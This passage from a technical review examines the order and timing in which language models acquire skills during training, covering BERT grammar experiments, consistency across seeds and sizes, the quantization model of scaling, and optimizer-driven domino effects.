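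Similar changes can continue after test scores level off. In Pythia models, *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found early features that respond to single tokens and later ones that respond to grammatical classes, such as nouns formed from verbs. This shift continued after accuracy on the grammar tests had levelled off. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, report that features for specific concepts appear only in models that are large enough and have been trained for long enough.

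### The sudden acquisition of grammar in BERT

The best experiment on whether a later skill requires an early structure used BERT, an older kind of model. BERT is a masked language model, which fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides instead of predicting the next token. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT models with three seeds and tracked how they learned grammar.

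In "The old dog chased a cat", "old" modifies "dog", and "cat" is the object of "chased". Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical links like these. For example, one head might connect verbs to their objects. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. They measured it by checking how often the heads linked a word to its correct grammatical partner in newspaper text. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence has a grammatical error. The model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, and guessing scores 50%.

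The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The attention structure appeared abruptly at the start of this drop, and the BLiMP score began to rise soon afterwards. Both changes remained abrupt under continuous measures, so pass-or-fail scoring did not cause the abruptness.

To test whether the structure mattered, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + k · (attention between grammatically linked words)

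A positive k penalises the structure and a negative k rewards it. These were the results after 100,000 steps, with the ordinary loss in the second column:

| Training | Loss | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% |
| Structure rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

When Chen and colleagues suppressed the structure throughout training, the sudden improvement in grammar did not happen, and they conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. That seems a little too strong, since these models still scored 67%, and the penalty used to suppress the structure may also have stopped them from using nearby words for other purposes. Across ordinary runs with different seeds, models with a stronger structure were not better at grammar. The experiment is still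 better evidence than the order of events alone, because changing the first step also changed the second.

Rewarding the grammatical structure helped early in training but did harm later, while briefly suppressing it had the opposite effect. When it was suppressed, the models developed a different strategy around step 6,000 that seems to depend less on how words are linked. If the suppression ended well before then, the grammatical structure appeared earlier and was stronger than usual. If it continued for too long, the structure never appeared in its usual sudden form. Results were worst when the suppression ended while the model was adopting the other strategy.

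Brief suppression lowered the loss only slightly, to 1.75 instead of 1.77, and the benefit was no longer significant in longer runs. BERT also predicts missing words from the words on both sides, so the timing of these events may differ in models that predict the next token.

### Why simpler patterns come first

Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, a tendency that researchers call simplicity bias. Part of the reason is how training changes the weights. Take a very small network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and must learn to multiply it by s in total. Training changes a at a rate proportional to

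b · (s − ab)

and changes b in the same way, with a in place of b. If both weights start near zero, both change very slowly at first, because each one's progress depends on the other. Then growth speeds up, and it levels off as ab approaches s. If a and b start out equal, the time needed to get halfway is about log(s/p₀) / 2s, where p₀ is the starting value of ab.

Suppose there are two such patterns, a strong one with s = 1 and a weak one with s = 0.1, and p₀ is 0.001 for both. The network has half learned the strong pattern by time 3.5, when the weak one has reached only 2% of its final value. It takes until time 23 to half learn the weak one. A larger network of this kind learns its patterns one after another, with pauses between them, so it becomes more complex in steps. Hoogland and colleagues point out that this theory covers only deep linear networks, which do nothing but multiply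 and add. Transformers do more than that, but word frequency is a good candidate for a strong pattern because it helps with almost every prediction.

Another explanation comes from Bayesian statistics, and it is the reason Hoogland and colleagues expected λ to mark stages. With n training examples, the favoured region of the landscape is roughly the one with the lowest value of

F = n · L + λ · log n

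where L is the loss. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but its λ is higher by 10. With 5,000 examples, the better loss is worth 50 and the extra complexity costs about 85, so the simple solution wins. The two are equal at about 9,100 examples, and beyond that the complex solution wins. The change can be sudden because n grows much faster than log n. This formula describes an ideal statistical learner, however, and it is still unclear how well it describes the way developers train networks.

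Simple strategies can also interfere with better ones. Chen and colleagues think BERT's attention structure is a simple strategy that competes with a useful alternative, which would explain why rewarding that structure raised the final loss.

It would be circular to call a pattern simple because models learn it early. Ge and colleagues avoided this by having another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5 based on the text that activated them. More complex features tended to reach full strength later, but the correlation was only 0.309, so complexity accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in timing. Models also don't always become more complex as they learn. In the experiment by Hoogland and colleagues, λ̂, an estimate of the model's complexity, fell while the previous-token heads were forming, and neither of these theories fully explains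 why.

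## Is the order the same across seeds, sizes and training data?

The broad stages of learning are much the same in all the language models researchers have compared, but the order of individual skills varies more. Perhaps a quarter of all pairs of skills come in the opposite order in a large model than in a small one, and some skills appear in one run but never in another that differs only in its seed.

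### Ten seeds at each of five sizes

Van der Wal and colleagues compared ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Apart from two of the 50 runs, models of the same size had similar scores throughout training.

They also trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict properties of a text, such as its parts of speech or topic, from a model's internal activity. At most model sizes, the probes' scores rose quickly between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and then levelled off on most tasks. The average correlation between the curves of different sizes was 0.99. This is weak evidence that the order is the same across sizes, because all the curves start low, rise and flatten at about the same time, and they would correlate strongly even if a few skills swapped places.

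Models with the same score can still give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (share of identical answers − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 if two runs always give the same answer and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. On two sets of school science questions, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If chance agreement is 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. The early peak probably occurs because the models all start with the same wrong answers. Later, two runs can reach the same score at the same step even though each gets many questions right that the other gets wrong.

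The two exceptions were both models with 410 million parameters. Their loss spiked and their scores dropped. To find out when these runs went wrong, van der Wal and colleagues described every checkpoint by statistics of its weights, such as their average size and spread, and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. Ordinary runs passed through the five states in order. The two outliers entered the third state too early, never made the usual move to the fourth, and later fell back to an earlier state. They departed from the usual sequence long before their scores fell, but this was little use as a warning, because reliably predicting a run's final score required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

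The other eight runs of that size also varied in timing, moving from the first state to the second at step 18,000 on average, give or take 22,600 steps. Models with 160 million parameters all made this move at about step 2,000. The states describe weights rather than skills, but the result is a reason not to assume that larger models are more consistent across seeds. PolyPythias stops at 410 million parameters because repeated runs are expensive. It compares scores but doesn't rank skills by when they emerge, so we can't use it to work out how often two particular skills swap places between seeds.

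### Models with different seeds disagree most on rare words

Fehlauer and colleagues looked at disagreement between seeds in more detail. They took five of the ten seeds at each size and compared the probabilities that different runs gave to the next token at 4,662 places in a text. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) )

Here p and q are the probabilities from two runs, and the sum covers every token x in the vocabulary. If the runs agree exactly, the divergence is zero. If one run gives "York" 90% and the other gives it 50%, and we group all other tokens together, the divergence is about 0.37.

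| Training steps | How runs with different seeds compare |
|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | They are similar, because all of them give every token about the same probability |
| 16 to 256 | They quickly become more alike as they learn how common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | They quickly become less alike as they begin to use context |
| After 2,000 | They slowly become more alike again, except in the smallest models |

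The loss falls through all four phases, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the runs get better at predicting real text while diverging from each other. This could happen if one run learned what usually follows "New" before it learned what follows "stock", and another run did the reverse. We can't tell from the divergence alone whether the runs learned things in a different order or differed in some other way.

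The final phase starts at about the time induction heads form, and Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may make training more stable. The only evidence for this is that the two events coincide. Larger models converged again faster, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started.

Runs continued to agree on common tokens and on function words such as "the", "she" and "of". They disagreed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they disagreed more at the end of training than before it, when every run gave nearly uniform probabilities. If this holds for larger models, the seed should affect when a model learns an obscure technical term much more than when it learns basic grammar. Fehlauer and colleagues used a small sample of English text, but they found a broadly similar pattern on the BLiMP grammar test.

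### Skills that some runs never gain

Two skills have an order only if the model learns at least one of them. Zhao and colleagues found that some of their addition runs succeeded and others failed, and they found the same kind of split in grammar.

English turns "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, which gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?" A simpler rule would move the first auxiliary and produce "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial English in which every question fitted both rules. They also included statements in the training text and varied how many had a structure that favours the correct rule. They tested the models on questions for which the two rules give different answers. A model that always follows the correct rule scores 100%, and one that always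 follows the simpler rule scores 0%.

When 10% of the statements favoured the correct rule, each of the 80 seeds scored either 0% or between 80% and 100%. Even when all the statements favoured it, some seeds still learned the simpler rule. When 90% of the statements favoured the correct rule, models with three layers scored around 70% because they followed neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but a few scored 0%.

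The overall loss doesn't reveal such a split. In the experiment that retrained the small Qwen model on news and MMLU questions, the loss on the whole training mixture varied smoothly across the 80 runs, while the loss on the MMLU questions fell into separate clusters. Two runs could therefore have nearly identical overall loss curves even though only one produced a model with the skill.

Larger models were more reliable. With 10% MMLU questions in the mixture, the Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters sometimes failed to relearn the answer format, but the one with 1.5 billion always relearned it. Zhao and colleagues chose tasks and sizes at which success was uncertain, so we shouldn't expect most skills to behave like this. But a dangerous skill that a model is barely able to learn might, and the seed could then determine whether it appears at all.

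### The implicit curriculum hypothesis

Liu, Sun and colleagues made the largest comparison of learning order between models. Their implicit curriculum hypothesis is that skills emerge in a stable order across models, with component skills emerging before the composite skills built from them. They tested models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 tasks, of which 53 are simple and 38 are composite.

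Copying text and simple coreference, such as working out whom "she" refers to, came early in all the models. Changing the case of letters came next, followed by plurals and -ing forms. Translation and other tasks that need knowledge came later, and harder reasoning and many composite tasks came last or were never learned.

To compare the orders of two models, Liu, Sun and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. It ignores how far apart two skills are in time and uses only their places in the order. Here is an invented example:

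| Skill | Place in model 1 | Place in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 1 | 1 |
| Upper-casing | 2 | 3 |
| Plurals | 3 | 2 |
| Translation | 4 | 4 |
| Two-step sums | 5 | 5 |

If there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n · (n² − 1))

where n is the number of skills and d is the difference between a skill's places in the two models. Upper-casing and plurals each have a difference of 1, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1 and unrelated orders give about 0.

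With a pass mark of 80%, the rank correlations between real models ran from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81 over 45 pairs. If emergence times in two models follow a joint normal distribution without ties, a correlation of 0.81 means that two skills picked at random emerge in the same order in both models about 81% of the time. The figure is about 73% at a correlation of 0.64 and about 89% at 0.93, so even the most similar models would disagree on the order of roughly one pair of skills in nine.

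The real data have many ties, though, because all the skills a model never learned share last place, and these ties probably raise the correlations. Fourteen of the 38 composites involve spelling a word backwards, and scores on such tasks usually stayed at zero. If two models both failed these 14 and learned the other 77 skills in unrelated orders, their rank correlation would still be about 0.39. With 30 shared failures, it would be about 0.69. It is useful to know that different models fail at the same tasks, but we can infer little from this about the order of the skills they do learn.

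The agreement also depends heavily on how one defines emergence:

| Pass mark | Mean rank correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Half of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Liu, Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to weak models, but ties may be another reason. A model that never gets above 10% on a task has no emergence time under an absolute threshold but has one under a relative threshold, so the relative threshold leaves fewer skills tied for last place. Whatever the causes, the study gives much stronger support for a stable order in which models become competent at tasks than for a stable order in which they start to make progress.

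The results for composite tasks were also mixed. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite appeared after both components or at the same checkpoint as the later one. In 19 cases it appeared before one component, and in 3 it appeared before both. The total of 76 is twice the number of composites in the paper's task list, and the reason is unclear.

The paper has other inconsistencies. The text describes nine models, but the main table has ten, including a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The comparisons at other pass marks leave that model out, which reduces the number of pairs to 36. These comparisons use 93 to 107 tasks per pair, although the paper describes 91. The paper also says that checkpoints are roughly 20 billion tokens apart, but 20 or so checkpoints per model, spread evenly over a trillion tokens, would be about 50 billion apart. These inconsistencies don't overturn the main finding,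 though wider checkpoint spacing would create more ties.

Most of the study's tasks are short exercises with one-word answers, and even the hardest are far easier than writing a working program. The checkpoints cover at most the first trillion tokens of training, while the OLMo 2 models were trained on 4 trillion or more. The study also includes only one run of each model, so we don't know whether two runs of the same model with different seeds would give a correlation higher than 0.81.

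### Predicting a learning curve from inside the model

Liu, Sun and colleagues also asked whether a model's internal activity could reveal when it had learned a task. They left out one composite task at a time and tried to predict its scores at all the checkpoints of that model:

1. For each task, give the model prompts with solved examples, and keep the prompts that it answers correctly.
2. Average the model's internal activity on these prompts at the point where it begins its answer. The result is a list of numbers, called a function vector, that represents the task.
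3. Measure how similar the function vector of the missing task is to those of the other tasks.
4. Predict the missing task's score at each checkpoint from the other tasks' scores at the same checkpoint, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors.

Across 26 composites, the squared correlation between the predicted and real curves averaged between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model, and the average error was between 7 and 20 percentage points. In the OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the squared correlation was 0.99 for translating French into capitalised English but 0.51 for translating English into capitalised French.

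This shows that tasks with similar representations tend to have similar learning curves. However, many of the composite tasks are closely related. For example, the scores for turning "bonjour" into "HELLO" are easier to predict if you already have the scores for turning "BONJOUR" into "hello". When the researchers allowed only simple tasks in the last step, the average error grew by 13.5 points.

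Squared correlation can also make a prediction look better than it is, because a curve with the right shape scores well even at the wrong height. In the smallest Pythia model, removing the other composites raised the squared correlation from 0.68 to 0.72, while the average error grew from about 20 to 30 points.

The method can't yet predict a skill before it appears. A function vector requires correct answers, so it can't be computed from a checkpoint that always fails at the task. The prediction for a checkpoint also uses the other tasks' scores at that checkpoint, so it fills in a missing curve rather than forecasting a future one.

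### Does the training text matter more than the size?

The table of correlations in the same study allows a rough comparison between the effect of size and the effect of training data:

| Models | Main difference | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B | Training text and model generation | 0.93 |
| OLMo 2 7B and CrystalCoder 7B | Training text, with much more code for CrystalCoder | 0.92 |
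| OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1.4B | Training text | 0.92 |
| OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 2 13B | Size | 0.93 |
| OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 2 13B | Size | 0.72 |
| Pythia 410M and OLMo 2 13B | Size and training text | 0.64 |

The OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters learns skills in an order much closer to that of a similar-sized Pythia model than to that of the larger OLMo 2 model. This is also true with a pass mark of 50%, where its correlation is 0.91 with the Pythia model and 0.83 with the larger OLMo 2 model. A large difference in size therefore seems to change the order more than training on a different ordinary text does. Some of the similarity between the two small models may again come from ties, since they are likely to fail at many of the same tasks.

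The early phases of word prediction are just as robust to a change in training data. Michaelov and colleagues found that models go from single-word frequencies to longer and longer n-grams on two text collections, and in two non-transformer architectures, Mamba and RWKV.

All these text collections are large and mixed, however. A deliberate change to the data can have a bigger effect, as Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, showed with questions such as which of two countries has the larger area. A model can answer in three ways. It can pick the country whose name it has met more often, pick whichever comes first or last in the question, or use the actual areas. To find out which method a checkpoint was using, they fitted a formula to its answers:

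log-odds of choosing country 1 = w₁ · log(count₁ / count₂) + w₂ · log(area₁ / area₂) + b

Each count is the number of times a country had appeared in the training text so far. Every pair of countries appeared in both orders, so b measures a preference for a position in the question. Chan and colleagues then removed one term at a time and checked how much worse the formula predicted the model's answers.

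They trained models with 163 million parameters on about 1.1 billion tokens and varied the share of sentences that correctly compared two countries. At 0.1%, the models relied first on frequency, then on position, and began to use the actual areas around step 2,500. At 0.01% or none, they still relied on position at the end of training. At 1%, they went straight from frequency to the actual areas within the first 1,000 steps. Reliance on frequency peaked at about step 200 in every case. The data therefore determined which stages occurred and how long they lasted, but the stages that occurred always came in the same order.

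### Do larger models follow the same order faster?

An early study, *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, compared six of Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and concluded that all sizes learn the same things in the same order. It compared them mainly by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 10, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

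Models of different sizes made similar predictions when they had the same perplexity. After a tenth of its training, the 1.3-billion-parameter model had finished learning some tokens, mostly prepositions, articles and punctuation. The larger models had also finished learning these tokens at that stage, but small models were still improving on many of the tokens that the largest had finished.

The paper also examined texts to which a small model gives a higher probability than a large one does. These were grammatical but strange, as in "Fortunately, it wasn't all that great." At first, all the models gave such texts increasing probability. The smallest model went through only this first stage, while the larger ones later learned that people rarely write this way.

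Perplexity also predicted scores on 74 multiple-choice tasks regardless of model size, and Du and colleagues later found a similar link between loss and test scores in their own models. If each skill appears at a certain loss, and larger models reach that loss after fewer tokens, they should learn skills in the same order but sooner.

Chan and colleagues found a shared order in OLMo 2 models trained on natural text without any added comparisons. In models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, frequency came first, then position, then the actual values. Not every stage appeared in every model or task, but the 32-billion-parameter model went through all three.

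In the study by Liu, Sun and colleagues, the skill orders of the smallest and largest OLMo 2 models had a rank correlation of 0.72, which is hard to reconcile with an order that depends on loss alone. The OPT results may look more consistent because they average over many tokens or tasks, which hides skills that change places in the order. Both comparisons also have only one run per size, so some of these changes may be due to the seed.

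Newer evidence is mixed. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) ranked seven standard tests by how many independent directions the models' internal activity used on each. Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters gave identical rankings. At 2.8 billion parameters, the rank correlation with the smallest model was 0.964, which for seven items without ties means two adjacent tests swapped places. These rankings describe internal geometry and may not match the order in which skills emerge. On a separate logic task, the 410-million-parameter model rose to 28% at step 100,000 and then fell to 4%. A small model can evidently gain part of a skill and then lose it, and recording only when the skill emerged would miss the loss.

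*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) found that, with the same amount of training data, larger models memorised new facts about an invented system of categories faster than smaller ones but were slower to generalise them to related categories. For example, if all wugs have tails and a dax is a kind of wug, then a dax has a tail. Memorising could still come first at every size. But if the gap between memorising and generalising grows with size, a third skill that a small model learns after generalising could come before generalising in a large one.

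An experiment on 12-billion-parameter models suggests that a small model's order is still useful for training a large one. Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control*, set a target for each of several skills and wrote a program that kept shifting the training data towards the skills furthest from their targets. They recorded the sequence of data mixtures for a model with 70 million parameters. Then they trained the large model evenly on all the skills for three rounds, found the matching point in the small model's sequence, and replayed the sequence from there.

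On simple reading puzzles, the large model reached all its targets in all eight runs and needed on average 31% less training data than with an even mixture, though the 95% interval is wide, from 5% to 51%. In a related test on academic subjects, most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reversed the sequence or replaced it with a fixed mixture. Choi and colleagues don't claim that small models always reveal a good order for large ones. The puzzle runs used less than a million tokens each. The recorded sequence shows which skills needed extra data at each point, so it is only indirect evidence about the order in which a model learns from ordinary text.

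## Are skills learned in order of how often the data need them?

Perhaps the simplest explanation for the order is that a model first learns whatever helps with the most predictions. English grammar helps with almost every sentence, so a model would learn it before the boiling point of bromine, which hardly ever matters. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a mathematical theory that predicts the order in which skills appear and how long each one takes to learn. The evidence supports the predicted order better than the predicted times.

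### The quantization model

Michaud and colleagues start from the idea that a smooth loss curve can be the sum of many small jumps. They make three assumptions:

1. Predicting text takes a long list of separate pieces of knowledge and skill. A network either has one of these or lacks it. They call each one a quantum (plural quanta), after the indivisible packets of energy in Max Planck's physics.
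2. Some quanta lower the average loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first.
3. The use frequency of a quantum, which is the share of training examples whose prediction needs it, falls with its rank according to a power law.

If k is the rank of a quantum, pₖ is its use frequency and a is a positive constant, the power law is

pₖ ∝ k^−(1+a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a is 0.5, so that the exponent is −1.5. Going from rank 10 to rank 1,000 multiplies k by 100, and 100^1.5 is 1,000. The training text therefore needs the skill ranked 10 a thousand times as often as the skill ranked 1,000.

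Now suppose a network has learned the first n quanta. To keep the sum simple, Michaud and colleagues assume that each example needs only one quantum, and that learning it lowers the loss on that example by the same amount whichever quantum it is. The remaining loss, meaning the loss above the floor that no model can get below, is then proportional to the share of examples that need a quantum the network hasn't learned:

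remaining loss ∝ Σ pₖ over all k > n ≈ constant · n^−a

With a = 0.5, when the network has learned 100 skills, just under 8% of examples still need a skill it hasn't learned. When it has learned 10,000, the share is just under 0.8%. Learning a hundred times as many skills cuts the remaining loss by a factor of ten.

The exponent for model size follows if every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C. A network with N parameters has room for N/C quanta, so

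remaining loss ∝ N^−a

For data, suppose a network needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it. A training set of D examples contains about D·pₖ that use quantum k, so the last quantum the network can learn is the one for which D·pₙ = τ. Solving for n gives n ∝ D^(1/(1+a)), and

remaining loss ∝ D^−(a/(1+a))

With a = 0.5, halving the remaining loss takes four times as many parameters or eight times as much data.

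The number of training steps has the same exponent as data if the time to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/pₖ. The reasoning is that if half as many examples use a quantum, the average training step pushes the weights towards it half as hard, so learning it should take twice as long. Here are the predictions for a = 0.5, if we suppose that the commonest skill takes 100 steps:

| Rank of the skill | Share of examples that need it | Steps to learn it |
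|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 100 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 3,200 |
| 100 | 0.038% | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.0012% | 3.2 million |

The network should learn the 10th most common skill in a thousandth of the time it needs for the 1,000th. The theory assumes that all skills are equally difficult and that none depends on another, so only frequency affects how soon each is learned. Real skills differ in difficulty, so a model may learn a rare but easy skill before a common but hard one.

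The theory also offers a reason why some test scores jump and others climb gradually. If a test depends on a single quantum, or on several of similar rank, its score should jump. If it depends on quanta that are far apart in the ranking, its score should climb as the network learns them one by one.

### A test with 500 artificial skills

To test whether networks behave like this, Michaud and colleagues built a task in which they could set how often each skill was needed. It consists of parity puzzles, in which the network must say whether the number of 1s in certain positions of a string is odd or even. For example, if the positions are 1, 3 and 4 and the string is 10110, all three positions contain a 1, so the answer is odd. The network has to discover the positions from examples, and finding only two of the three doesn't help, because the third bit is equally likely to make the total odd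 or even.

Their task, multitask sparse parity, combines 500 of these puzzles. Each input has 100 random bits and 500 control bits. Exactly one control bit is 1, and its position identifies the puzzle to solve. Each puzzle uses its own three positions among the random bits. Michaud and colleagues set the puzzles' frequencies by a power law with a = 0.4, so a batch of 20,000 inputs has about 6,900 examples of the most common puzzle and about one of the rarest.

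On each puzzle, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell smoothly. This is the pattern that the theory predicts. The times didn't match, however. Michaud and colleagues counted a puzzle as learned when its loss fell below 0.1 bits, and found that

learning time ∝ p^−0.81

By this formula, a puzzle that is 1,000 times rarer takes only about 270 times as long.

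The average loss also fell faster during training than predicted, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29. The shorter learning times can explain only part of this, since putting 0.81 into the derivation raises the predicted exponent to about 0.35. The small number of puzzles may explain some of the rest. The derivation assumes an unlimited number of increasingly rare skills, but here the loss approaches zero once the network has solved most of the 500 puzzles.

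When Michaud and colleagues varied the amount of data, the number of puzzles learned grew with it roughly as predicted. The results for model size were noisier, perhaps because the starting weights affect which puzzles a small network learns.

The experiment shows that learning skills in order of frequency can produce a smooth loss curve. Michaud and colleagues built the task to satisfy their own assumptions, with separate skills of the same kind and a power law of frequencies, so it can't establish that language works this way.

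### Looking for quanta in a language model

Nobody has a list of the quanta of English, so Michaud and colleagues looked for signs of them in the Pythia models. They recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens at several model sizes. On some tokens, the loss fell sharply at one size, as it should if the prediction depends on a single quantum. On most tokens, it fell at several sizes, which could mean that the prediction depends on several quanta.

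They point out that this interpretation assumes the theory is true. Gradual improvement could also mean that models don't learn in discrete pieces. They also had only one run of each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

They then tried to sort tokens by the skill that predicts them, using gradients. The gradient for a token shows how the loss on that token would respond to a small change in each weight. If a model uses the same internal machinery for two predictions, the same weights should matter to both, and the gradients should be similar. The method has three steps:

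1. Pick 10,000 tokens to which the smallest Pythia model gives a probability of more than about 90%, leaving out the ones it could simply copy from earlier in the text.
2. Compute the gradient for each token and measure the angle between every pair of gradients.
3. Use a standard clustering program to put tokens with similar gradients into the same group.

Many of the 400 groups made sense. In one, the model continued a sequence of numbers. In most groups, the model predicted the same token each time, usually for the same reason. In a second model, trained on simple stories, one group consisted of commas after openings such as "One day". Other groups had no clear meaning. The method also puts each token in only one group, although Michaud and colleagues think that most tokens need several quanta.

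The group sizes give a rough test of the power law. The loss of the Pythia models falls with model size with an exponent of about 0.083. If this is the value of a, group size should fall with rank k as k^−1.083. The measured exponent was about −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and describe the result as tentative. Even 0.2 may be too low, because the method gave about −1.1 on the parity puzzles, where the true exponent is −1.4.

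The groups also come from a finished model, so their sizes may reflect how often the model uses a skill, but they don't show when it learned the skill.

### Frequent words come first

In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024) studied the timing of learning on real text. They trained a model with 124 million parameters five times, with a new seed and data order each time, and saved 222 checkpoints per run. At each checkpoint, they measured the loss on a million tokens of text kept out of the training data.

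A token counts as learned at its age of acquisition, which is the training step at which its smoothed loss curve first falls halfway from the loss of a random guess to the lowest loss the model ever reaches on that token.

The models learned frequent tokens earlier than rare ones. They also predicted frequent tokens better by the end of training and were less likely to forget them, and different runs agreed more closely on them. These effects were stronger for tokens that often follow the words just before them. Tokens after short contexts, or after contexts made of common words, had only a slight advantage once Chang and colleagues took the token itself into account.

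Part of the frequency effect, though, comes from how acquisition is defined. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a random guess has a loss of 15.6 bits. If a model eventually predicts a token perfectly, the halfway point is 7.8 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 220. A model that has learned only how common each token is already gives that much probability to any token that makes up more than 1 in 220 of the text. It therefore counts as having acquired a word like "the" before it has learned to use context. At step 100, 99.8% of the tokens these models produced were "the", a comma or a full stop.

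The halfway point is also a relative threshold, so it is easier to reach on tokens that the model never predicts well. If the loss on a token never gets below 9 bits, the halfway point is 12.3 bits, or a probability of about 1 in 5,000. The age of acquisition is therefore a better measure of when a prediction began to improve than of when it became accurate.

How often a token appears is also different from how often a skill is needed. The digit 7 is common, but few of its appearances require a model to multiply. The results fit the idea that frequency sets the order of learning, but they come from tests on words rather than skills.

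Chang and colleagues also found that the loss on a single token often rose or fell suddenly, and that these changes were surprisingly consistent across the five runs. This makes it less likely that sharp changes are just noise, as Michaud and colleagues worried they might be in their single runs. But the sudden rises are hard to reconcile with the quantization model, in which training only adds skills.

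Deliberately changing how often a skill appears in the training data gives better evidence than a correlation. Chan, Huang and colleagues did this with the skill of comparing countries' areas, and more frequent practice clearly led to earlier learning. Their figures are too coarse to show whether ten times as much practice cut the learning time to a tenth.

### The domino effect

In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu, Michaud and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why rare skills arrive sooner than the 1/p rule predicts. They trained a small network on two parity puzzles, one ten times as common as the other. By the 1/p rule, the rare puzzle should take ten times as long to learn, but it took only about twice as long. They call this the domino effect, and it happened because the network began to make rapid progress on the rare puzzle as soon as it had learned the common one.

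The main cause seems to be the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. In plain gradient descent, each weight moves in proportion to its gradient. A common skill contributes more to the gradient than a rare one, so the two improve at the same time but at speeds set by their frequencies, which is where the 1/p rule comes from.

Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. SignGD, an extreme version of Adam, moves every weight by the same amount and takes only the direction from the gradient. Suppose the common skill pulls a weight up with a strength of 0.9 and the rare skill pulls it down with a strength of 0.1. The total is +0.8, so the weight moves one full step up, as it would without the rare skill. Once the network has learned the common skill, that pull disappears, the total becomes −0.1, and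 the weight moves one full step down. The rare skill then improves as fast as the common one did, however rare it is.

Liu, Liu and colleagues compared the optimizers in a simplified model with two skills. With SignGD, the rare skill took at most about twice as long to learn as the common one, even when their frequencies were very unequal. With plain gradient descent, the ratio of learning times grew in proportion to the difference in frequency. Adam's ratio fell between the other two.

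They describe the competition between skills with an equation. Let uᵢ be the part of skill i that the network has yet to learn, which starts at 1 and falls towards 0:

duᵢ/dt = −η · pᵢuᵢ / (Σ pⱼuⱼ + N₀)

Here η sets the overall speed of learning, and N₀ stands for wasted effort, which grows when training is noisier. If we ignore the waste, the network makes the same total progress in every unit of time. Each skill's share of that progress depends on how common the skill is and how much of it remains to be learned.

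If two skills have use frequencies of 90% and 10% and η is 1, the network learns nine-tenths of the common skill by time 1.13 and nine-tenths of the rare one by time 1.9. The rare skill takes 1.7 times as long, although it is used only a ninth as often.

If every skill is far more common than the next, the network learns them strictly one at a time and spends equally long on each. The skill ranked n then appears at a time proportional to n. Liu, Liu and colleagues call this the Domino model. We can compare it with the other rules by going back to the skills ranked 10 and 1,000, with a = 0.5:

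| Rule for learning time | How much longer the skill ranked 1,000 takes |
|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/p | 1,000 times |
| Proportional to p^−0.81, as measured on the parity puzzles | about 270 times |
| One skill at a time | 100 times |

The common skill is learned first under all of these rules, so the domino effect doesn't contradict the predicted order. But it can throw off forecasts of when a rare skill will be learned based on its frequency, because the skill could appear ten times sooner than the 1/p rule suggests.

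Skills are less reliably learned in order of frequency when a network has more skills to learn than it has room for. In simulations by Liu, Liu and colleagues, improving one skill made others better or worse. Some skills got worse during training, and some ended up below the level of random guessing. A rare skill that benefits from a common one could then overtake a skill of middling frequency that doesn't. The researchers conjecture that today's language models are in this situation. If so, frequency would be an imperfect guide to the order, even among equally difficult skills.

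### Do the exponents fit real models?

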